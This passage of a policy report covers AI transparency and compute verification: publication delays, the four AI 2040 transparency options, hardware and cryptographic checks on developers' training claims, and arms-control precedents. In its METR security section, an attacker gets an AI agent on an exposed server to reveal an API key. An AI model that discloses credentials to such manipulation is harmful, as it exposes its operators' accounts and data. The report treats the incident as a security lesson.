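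| Classification | Officials and contractors with clearance | Government tests and intelligence | It excludes most AI experts |
| Export controls on technical data | People the rules allow to receive it | Weights and detailed methods | They restrict sharing but inform nobody |

How long a company should delay publication depends on how quickly the information loses value. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, rivals will on average double their efficiency in about 4.6 months. A technique that doubles efficiency therefore gives a lead of about five months, and one that improves it tenfold gives about 15 months. After that, publishing the technique hurts the developer less, although it would still help a rival that never found it. Forecasters can use old data if it is consistent, but officials need to know about a dangerous model immediately.

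A reading room best protects information that is too long to memorise. Nobody can memorise the results of 10,000 experiments, but a good researcher can remember a one-paragraph description of a new training method. The most valuable secrets about efficiency may be short enough to remember, so companies have reason to keep them out of reading rooms.

Less obviously, confidentiality agreements limit what the best-informed experts can tell legislators. METR allows its staff to report that one company's model did better than another's on a particular kind of task. Outside official communications, it asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no company has anything close to being able to do a certain task. A legislator might want to ask an expert about exactly that, but the answer could reveal what METR knows about unreleased models.

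Classification and export controls both restrict information by law, but they cover different things. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That includes the results of its own tests, but not a company's research just because it is sensitive. Export controls can apply to private technical data, and showing controlled data to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export. A broad export rule could keep foreign evaluators, and some of a developer's own staff, from seeing the data they need. The controls generally stop applying once information is public, so they tend to make companies more cautious about publishing.

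For most facts in this field, the best default seems to be tiered disclosure with a fixed date when confidentiality ends. The regulator gets the details early. The public gets the total immediately, and the details once they have lost most of their competitive value.

### Two decisions in November 2026

McCandlish gave two reasons for Anthropic's redactions, commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping others go faster. Both favour withholding, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. He called the decision a trade-off and said in the statement ETV Bharat published that the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

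His safety argument works only if the missing material would help rivals and they don't already know it. A breakdown of progress by stage of training probably meets both conditions. If rivals learned that most of the gain came from one stage, they could quickly move people and chips there. But Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress. Rivals would learn from an overall estimate, given as a wide range, that better methods exist, but not where to look for them, and the estimate would help forecasters a great deal. Anthropic had good reason to keep the breakdown from the public, but it should probably have released the overall figure.

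OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures that month. Frontier developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures despite the real disadvantage to itself.

The shared limits that Pachocki hoped for depended on other companies publishing too. Microsoft and Anthropic soon did, so OpenAI learned something about its rivals in return. The first company to publish takes the biggest risk, since the others may read its figures and publish nothing. A regulator could remove that risk by requiring every developer to publish on the same day.

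OpenAI's decision may also have been easier because the figures had begun to look good after years of little improvement. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have published the curve in 2025. Under a voluntary system, companies will tend to disclose figures when they look good, which is another reason to set in advance which figures to publish and when.

Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspected that METR's unredacted report contained the equivalent scores for Anthropic, though he had no private information. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that OpenAI's release showed such figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that trains more efficiently than its rivals may reveal more by publishing the same kind of curve.

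Anthropic then published its curve anyway, partly to explain why it thought pretraining loss was insufficient as a limit. IT之家 reported that Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure. If Calvin was right about METR's report, Anthropic released figures about a month after redacting them. Companies should have to review their redactions at set intervals, because the reasons for withholding information may no longer hold a month later.

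### The four options in AI 2040

AI 2040 is a scenario with proposals for how the United States and China could agree to control AI development. Its transparency plan gives four options for how much AI research the public should see under such a deal. All four are meant to let the two governments check each other without relying on trust, protect model weights from theft by states, and keep frontier models available to consumers.

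The first option, total research transparency, would make nearly all algorithms, code and experiments public immediately. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside secure data centres. Members of the public could buy compute there and run their own experiments on frontier models. Anyone could read a copy of all information leaving the data centres, which would pass through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second.

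A limit on upload speed helps prevent the theft of model weights because the files are so large, but it does little to stop someone from leaking an algorithm. At one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to send a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. With 1% of the connection, it would take more than three years. A written description of a new algorithm could be sent over the full connection in a fraction of a second.

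The main argument for this option is that outside experts could check the companies' case that a model is safe. Governments would no longer have to rely on company staff, who have a conflict of interest, to interpret the evidence. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods, since their rivals would get those methods immediately. It would be harder to train a model to serve someone's interests in secret, because the training process would be visible.

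But secret projects elsewhere could copy the published methods. According to the plan itself, companies might also avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they couldn't keep the results private. It describes opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch as likely.

Filtered transparency, the second option, would put the researchers and their computers inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors. Model weights could leave for the data centres that serve customers, the auditors could send out redacted reports, and researchers could go home. This would give the two governments enough access to verify a deal while revealing less to everyone else. But a fairly small group of insiders would have to find every flaw in a safety argument, and the researchers would take ideas with them when they left.

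The third option, algorithmic security, closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and stopping them from communicating with the outside. It protects methods best, but outsiders have to trust the auditors almost completely, because too little information gets out for anyone to correct them.

The fourth option is to ban AI research that needs a lot of compute. There would be no new methods to leak, and inspectors could enforce the ban without seeing any algorithms. The world would also forgo new frontier models and any benefits they might have brought.

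The plan roughly guesses that 67%, 47% and 14% of algorithmic progress would leak under the first three options. If the sites improved efficiency sixfold a year and these shares apply on a log scale, a secret project relying entirely on leaks would improve about 3.3-fold, 2.3-fold or 1.3-fold a year. On these guesses, filtering reports does fairly little to stop leaks as long as people can go home, and confining the researchers does much more. The plan invites security experts to make better estimates.

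The plan recommends total research transparency because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. That judgement depends on the rest of the deal, which would limit how fast companies could develop new algorithms. Without such a limit, publishing everything would give every developer the roadmap that McCandlish was worried about. The plan therefore gives only weak support for publishing training methods now, while companies are still competing freely. Filtered transparency is the closest of the four to what METR has at Anthropic, though neither METR's reviewers nor Anthropic's researchers have to live on site.

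### Security after sharing

Once a developer shares a secret, keeping it safe also depends on the recipient. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026.

In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw silently disabled the login check and left the server exposed for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal a key to METR's account for public models and used it for three weeks. The credits were free to METR but would have cost about $600,000. METR had trouble spotting the theft because its researchers use so much AI that the traffic looked normal. It also had no way to cap spending on the key.

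The May incident was more worrying for anyone sharing secrets. Attackers used AI agents to search METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. They may have been after access to frontier models. METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database through a public website, and somebody had loaded sensitive model data into that database by mistake. The attackers probed the opening but apparently didn't find the bug that would have let them in. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR (2026) called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

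METR already had detailed rules, which it had published in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming the developer. Researchers evaluating a model work on a separate, secret copy of the evaluation code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips. These rules limit how much one careless person or one break-in can reveal, but they did not stop data from ending up in a database where it didn't belong.

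An outside auditor had also examined METR's security, according to METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). This type of audit checks the design of a system's controls on a particular date, not how well they work over time. METR's audit covered its evaluation platform, but the March attacker got in through a researcher's personal server. A regulator choosing reviewers should therefore ask for regular penetration tests that include the tools staff set up for themselves.

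The safest approach is to give recipients less material that could leak. Reviewers can examine the most sensitive records on the developer's systems and take away only their conclusions, as METR's team at Anthropic largely can. This makes reviewers more dependent on the company, so it makes sense for training methods and unreleased weights but not for routine figures such as annual compute, which would do little harm if METR's copy leaked.

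### Governments that keep secrets too

A government that receives information from developers may withhold it from everyone else. The US framework for testing frontier models is the clearest recent case. In early November 2026, about three months after reportedly finalising the framework, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

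Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If developers knew the questions in a classified test of hacking ability, they could train their models to do well or badly on it. Foreign governments might also learn from the questions which weaknesses American agencies know about. But officials can also use secrecy to hide favouritism towards one company or how little testing they have done.

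The government can decide separately whether to publish each fact in the framework. The test questions should stay classified, as should detailed results that would help an attacker. The government could publish how many models it has tested, how long the tests took, which agencies took part, and what happens when a model does badly. It could also publish the rules for handling developers' secrets, which would help companies decide whether to share those secrets. Developers that take part presumably know most of the procedure already, so classifying it mainly hides it from the public and from companies that haven't yet joined.

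## Checking reports without exposing secrets

A regulator that receives a developer's compute figure still has to check it. Inspecting the code, data and model would be one way, but the developer has good reason to keep all three secret. Researchers who study agreements between rival states have designed ways to check such claims without exposing secrets, and most of these would also work between a regulator and a company. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

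*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer produce its models and their outputs in the way it declared? Do the models have the properties it claims? Did its known data centres do any other large jobs? Does it have any secret data centres? Most technical methods address only some of these questions, so an inspector needs several methods.

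### Lodging a fingerprint of the records

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep its records secret now and prove later that it hasn't changed them. The developer runs a file, such as a training log or a saved model, through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The developer sends the inspector the string and keeps the file. If a question comes up later, the developer produces the file, and the inspector hashes it and compares the result with the original string. If the two match, this is the file the developer had when it sent the string.

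Someone could uncover a short record, such as a compute figure, by hashing every plausible value until one matched the developer's hash. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the figure before hashing it and reveals both later.

Commitments work well with delayed publication. A developer could file a commitment to its internal models' test scores every quarter and publish the scores a year later, and forecasters would know that it hadn't revised them in the meantime.

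A commitment proves that nobody has altered the records since the developer filed them, but not that they were true or complete. For example, a developer that trained five models but filed accurate records of only four would pass every check of those records.

Inspectors can make omissions harder by taking the fingerprints themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a network tap on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps would copy the traffic without interrupting it, hash it, and send the inspector only the hashes, while the developer kept the data. The inspector could later pick some hashes, ask for the data behind them, and check that it fit the work the developer had declared. This works only if every cable has a tap, so people still have to inspect the building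 for any without one.

The developer also needs to know that the taps aren't leaking its secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests splitting the light in the tap's output cable so that the developer receives a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer can then calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

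### Comparing declared work with what the chips could do

Compute accounting starts from the number of chips in a data centre. An inspector estimates how much work those chips could have done in a given period and subtracts the work the developer declared.

As an illustration, take the made-up cluster used earlier to show how outsiders estimate capacity from hardware. It could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its owner declares 2.6 × 10^26, the unexplained share is

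(3.1 × 10^26 − 2.6 × 10^26) / (3.1 × 10^26) ≈ 16%

The developer could have trained a significant model with the missing 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and about two-thirds of Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models.

It's also possible that nothing is missing. The capacity figure assumes that the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. If they achieved 33.5%, because of breakdowns or inefficient software, they could have done only the declared work. The inspector can't determine which explanation is right from the totals alone.

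A 16% gap is tolerable for a regulator who is tracking the pace of AI and needs compute figures to within perhaps 20%. It is more serious for an inspector enforcing a limit on training, because a whole undeclared model could account for it.

Counting chip-hours removes some of the uncertainty. The cluster had 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours, and its owner could account for each one as training, experiments, serving customers, repairs or idle time. The inspector then has to check that the declared jobs needed that many hours, and Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to do so. Hidden work might show up as declared jobs that seem too slow, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, or a pattern of power use that doesn't match them. But to recognise these signs, the inspector has to know how long an efficient version of each job would take and how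 much power it would draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Even if the totals match perfectly, they don't show what the work was. The developer may have labelled a training run as customer service.

### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can check what computation a developer ran by repeating some of it. During training, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, dividing the run into segments, and submits a hash of each saved state, along with hashes of the code and data used in each segment. Once the developer has submitted all the hashes, the inspector picks segments at random. For each one, a trusted computer loads the starting state, confirms its hash, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved state.

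*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a more granular version for fine-tuning, which checks a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The computer repeats the model's calculation, works out how the training data should change the model's parameters, and applies the change. The check fails if a hash doesn't match or the recalculated numbers differ from the recorded ones by more than an agreed tolerance.

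The inspector can learn a lot from a small sample. If a share p of the segments is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a developer has falsely declared 1% of its segments. Each check has a 99% chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 0.1% are false, the inspector has only about a 26% chance of finding one with 300 checks, and needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

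These numbers barely depend on how long the run was. If it had a million equal segments, 3,000 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the computing. The inspector should choose the number of checks based on how large a false declaration must be to matter. In the illustration above, a hidden run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would make up about 3.8% of the declared work, and 77 checks would have a 95% chance of finding part of it.

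The formula assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If checks caught only 80% of false segments, 300 checks would have a 91% chance of finding at least one when 1% of segments are false, and the inspector would need 373 checks to reach 95%. Baker and colleagues also say that researchers still need better tests for records fabricated to pass a re-run.

An honestly reported segment can also fail a check, because chips round their results at every step and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. A wider tolerance reduces false accusations but makes it easier for false work to pass. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya argues that an inspector can reproduce a model's answers exactly if the developer records a few details, including the type of chip, the software versions, how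 it divided the work between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Both sides would still need to agree on how to investigate a mismatch, which could result from cheating or a fault.

A zero-knowledge proof could make re-running unnecessary. The developer attaches a mathematical proof that the stated calculation produced the result. The inspector can check this proof without seeing the private inputs. These proofs are slow to make. For a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens, one proof took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

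Checking only a sample of requests makes this less of an obstacle. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, in a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation. But these figures are for models answering requests, and proving a frontier training run would take far more computation. The standard systems also require the developer to reveal the model's architecture.

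### Monitoring the hardware

Sensors can check a declared workload while it runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the chip idling and serving an AI model. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

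That is very good for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only one alarm. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at once, as would happen during a large training run. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, so somebody needs to repeat the test with frontier models.

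The method depends on a complete, uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, so the inspector at least knows something is wrong. A corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any warning, so inspectors have to supervise the recording closely. The sensor could help enforce a promise that a cluster is used only to serve customers, but inspectors can't use it to learn which model a developer trained or how good that model is.

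AI chips can provide more direct evidence of the jobs they run. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which runs a job in a protected area of the hardware and can issue a signed certificate of what ran there. An inspector could check the certificate without seeing the data. The main drawback is that the same chip runs the job and certifies it, so a security flaw undermines both. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

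Harack, the Oxford report's lead author, argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it would be foolhardy if the United States or China were trying hard to break it. A regulator checking a company in its own country could therefore start using it much sooner than two rival states could. The extra encryption can slow computation considerably, especially training, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

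Before a monitored job begins, inspectors may also want to check that a machine holds no undeclared model or data. They can have the developer fill the machine's memory with numbers that only a long calculation can produce, then request a random sample of them within a very short time limit. A machine that answers correctly in time must have stored the numbers, which leaves almost no room for anything else. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of this method by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, but could take more than 24 hours if the disks were included. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping a 100,000-chip cluster for a day would cost $4.8 million, so inspectors could probably wipe the disks only occasionally.

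### A facility that releases only the answer

The checks still have to run on a computer with access to the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together. The developer's own data centres submit hashes of their data as they work. When the inspector asks about a job, the developer sends the underlying data to the neutral site in encrypted form. The computers there confirm that it matches the hashes, run the agreed test, and release only the result.

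The inspector's test can stay secret too, so developers can't train a model to pass it. Secrecy also matters because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous information. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which neither side learns anything except the final score. According to Harack, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of mutual privacy on a smaller scale.

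A neutral testing site would be very useful for tracking AI progress. It could hold the secret shared text needed to compare developers' log-perplexity, test every developer's models on that text, including internal models, and publish one number for each model.

Cankaya would instead put a small facility inside each developer's data centre, so the models never have to leave. It would contain at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and a result could leave only if their outputs matched. The design uses several sets because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Many small facilities would mean more sites to guard, but a single neutral data centre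 would be an exceptionally attractive target for thieves.

Even brief answers can reveal secrets if the inspector asks enough questions. If each yes-or-no answer halves the range of possible values for a compute figure, ten answers narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance which questions the inspector can ask and how often.

A neutral facility also couldn't settle matters of judgement. It could recalculate METR's index-based estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic and rerun the models to confirm their scores, but outside reviewers would still have to judge how much of the acceleration AI caused.

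### Data centres that nobody declared

Checking declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. Using Epoch AI's data, it reports that researchers had located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's coverage has since risen to an estimated 46% of computing capacity.

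Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, which is currently slow for training a large model. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, in a year's time the same site could train an equally capable model in about 48 days.

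Tracking chips from the factory would keep new ones from reaching hidden sites, but it wouldn't find the chips that companies have already sold. Inspectors would have to find those mostly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. These methods need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

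A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can compare the declared sites with the developer's audited spending and reports from cloud providers. A developer would find it difficult to keep a large undeclared data centre out of both.

### How ready the methods are

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Other experts' estimates for verification between states using special hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

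The development times below come from Harack and colleagues, and the network tap costs come from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Time or cost | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments lodged by the developer | Usable now | Very cheap | Records may be incomplete |
| Network taps | Parts on sale, complete system untested | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost at its edge, about 0.2 to 1.5% inside it | Security against a hostile state |
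| Power and current sensors | Tested on one chip | Perhaps months to develop | False alarms and accuracy in large clusters |
| Sampled re-running | Small pilots | Depends on the number of checks | Exact reproduction and fabricated records |
| Confidential computing | On sale in recent chips | Can slow training substantially | Flaws in the chips |
| New security features inside chips | Research | Several years | Neither side may trust the manufacturer |
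| Neutral data centre | Design only | A few years, cost unknown | Protecting everyone's secrets in one place |

For a $10 billion data centre, taps at the edge would cost less than $1 million, and taps inside would cost $20 million to $150 million. The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record trading traffic. Taps inside an AI data centre are harder to build because they have to keep up with the enormous flow of data between chips.

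*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that power monitoring and physical inspection are available now, while measuring work inside the chip and proving how a developer trained a model still need research. The methods that states most need for a treaty are generally the least developed.

Engineers have made much more progress on the individual parts than on complete systems. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. But Amodo's assessment of the whole field graded the security of the computers that re-run the work, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports these grades and adds that nobody had begun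 attacking a re-running system to find its weaknesses.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is trying to fill part of that gap with an 18-month project on 16 H100s in a working research cluster. A government-funded institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. One target is to use the chips' power use to estimate how much computing they do, to within 10%. If Lucid achieves that, an inspector could begin to take a 16% discrepancy seriously, though an error shared by every chip would not average out across a cluster. Lucid says its system isn't ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

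Developers can lodge hashes of their training logs, saved models and test scores now, without waiting for any of this. Lodging a hash protects a record only from that day on, so inspectors who get a working re-running system in 2029 will be able to check training runs from 2027 only if developers lodged the hashes in 2027 and kept the files.

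## Sharing information between rival states

If the United States or China caught the other lying, it couldn't impose a fine or go to court, as a regulator can with a company. Each would also worry about how the other might use anything it learned. States faced the same problem with weapons long before AI and seldom solved it.

### Why arms control is rare

Rival states rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so can keep the same balance of power and save both a great deal of money. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and argues that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help the rival in a war or an arms race.

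The model has two states. The arming state can secretly spend money on a new weapon, and the attempt may fail. The monitoring state can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal. Under a deal, the arming state gives up the weapon in return for better terms on whatever the two are disputing. The arming state may cheat by trying to finish the weapon before anyone notices. The monitoring state may also break the deal, by using what its inspectors found to attack or to arm more effectively.

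A deal must therefore meet two conditions. Inspectors must see enough that the arming state expects to get caught if it cheats, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But they must not see so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, which is the security requirement.

Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the transparency requirement is

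(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than if it got caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 8, G is 50, λ is 10% and k is 1. Monitoring must then detect at least 44% of attempts in each period. If G rises to 70, it must detect 72%.

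The two requirements can easily conflict. Suppose inspectors need to see 60% of a site to be confident that nothing forbidden is happening there, but letting them see more than 40% would endanger the host. Then no level of access satisfies both sides. If engineers develop a method that gives inspectors the same confidence from seeing only 30%, any level from 30% to 40% will work. Alternatively, the host could move some of its secrets elsewhere. If it could then safely show 65% of the site, the old method would be good enough.

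In the model, the two states could always reach a deal, even when a valuable weapon makes cheating very tempting, if inspectors could see everything relevant without learning anything of military use. This assumes that the arming state can't make much progress before the other side can react.

### Iraq and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. The United States was secretly supporting his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Inspectors had good reason to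 enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could reveal how his guards protected him.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. This is a strong claim because it assumes that weapons were the main American motive. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent. Their explanation of the obstruction is better supported, since nearly all of it happened at palaces and security sites. Similarly, a state that turned inspectors away from a data centre might be complying with an AI agreement and protecting something else.

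The United States and the Soviet Union understood the problem from the start. Coe and Vaynman document that in 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the two countries discussed freezing their numbers of missiles and bombers. The United States proposed on-site inspections and the Soviets refused, but American officials had privately decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. SALT I succeeded in 1972 because each side could by then count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites couldn't show the missiles inside, so the agreement limited launchers rather than missiles.

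The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, needed inspectors because mobile launchers could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories. One Soviet plant was especially hard to monitor because it made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the plant's exit that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, through the closed canister. Inspectors could tell whether a banned missile was leaving without learning anything else about the permitted one.

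The sensor was one reason for the agreement. American negotiators also accepted that the Soviets could still hide some violations, and Soviet leaders had decided that inspections would mostly embarrass their own generals.

### What an inspector would learn about AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, applies this theory to AI. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines that the United States and China agree to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts, and to let a joint body monitor it. Neither country would have to limit its progress, only to warn the other.

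To check a declaration, the joint body might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how heavily the owner uses them and what they are running. From those answers it could also work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company organises its training. The same cluster might serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency at different times, so inspectors could also discover which sites do national security work.

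Daley notes that even a series of summary figures could show how often a company runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what more capable AI might infer from the same records in five years.

Daley worries most that this leads to a vicious circle. A state that fears such inferences will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Domestic opponents of the deal can then use the remaining uncertainty to argue for a stricter standard. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much risk a government would accept rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty signed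 that year left out underground tests.

The INF negotiations are evidence that this circle is avoidable, because a better instrument let the American side ask for less access. Daley similarly wants designers to separate the answer about compliance from everything else the equipment could reveal, and to let the inspected state check what the equipment collected and kept. He thinks nobody has shown that this can be done for AI against a hostile state.

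### Whether a leader would agree

Some American officials see their country's lead in AI as its best protection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that US companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). People who hold this view can reasonably argue that disclosure would give away some of the lead. China is short of advanced chips, so it would benefit greatly from learning how American companies get more out of each one.

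Daley accepts that a large lead could make monitoring impossible. If the leading country expects to gain a lasting and decisive advantage, warning its rival would weaken that advantage, so only the country behind would want an agreement to warn each other. He thinks such an agreement is plausible when both countries expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a monopoly, and reacting to a surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help them.

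In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that gives up a weapon gets something in return. Daley's warning agreement offers the leading state only information about a rival that is behind. The United States might therefore want something more, such as secure supplies of Chinese minerals, before agreeing. But it can't be certain that it leads, since the most capable models in both countries may be internal ones, and a warning from China becomes more valuable as that uncertainty grows.

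The argument about losing the lead is much stronger for training methods than for data centres. Outsiders already know much more about American sites than about Chinese ones, so the United States would probably learn more than China if both declared their data centres. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA reached a similarly mixed conclusion in 1951, expecting the Soviets to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research but the United States to learn more about general conditions in a closed country. A sensible exchange today would therefore cover chips and buildings but not training methods.

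### Whether a warning would come in time

The battleships that governments limited in the 1920s took years to build, so other governments had plenty of time to notice one. AI training is much faster. A site like Huawei's at Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks, so a developer could start and finish a training run of that size between two quarterly inspections. Better algorithms will keep shortening the time needed to train an equally capable model.

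Late detection is also less useful for AI than for warships, because an inspector can watch a country scrap a ship, but a developer can hide copies of a finished model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from extra inspections to loss of market access. He concedes that a compute threshold misses advances that need no new training run, such as letting a model reason for longer.

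This weakens the reassuring result in Coe and Vaynman's model, which depends on little happening before the monitoring state can react. A country that learns of a training run on the run's second day still gains only a few weeks. What it can do in that time depends on whether it has already decided how to respond.

### What worked in nuclear inspection

Mauricio Baker drew a more optimistic lesson from the same history. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the inspection systems behind nuclear agreements and concluded that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that states had already managed. States would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and a limited first system that they could expand quickly.

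Declaring sensitive sites has good precedent. Almost every country discloses where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. For more sensitive places, states have used managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or close off rooms as long as inspectors can still verify what they need to.

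| Nuclear practice | Possible AI version | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
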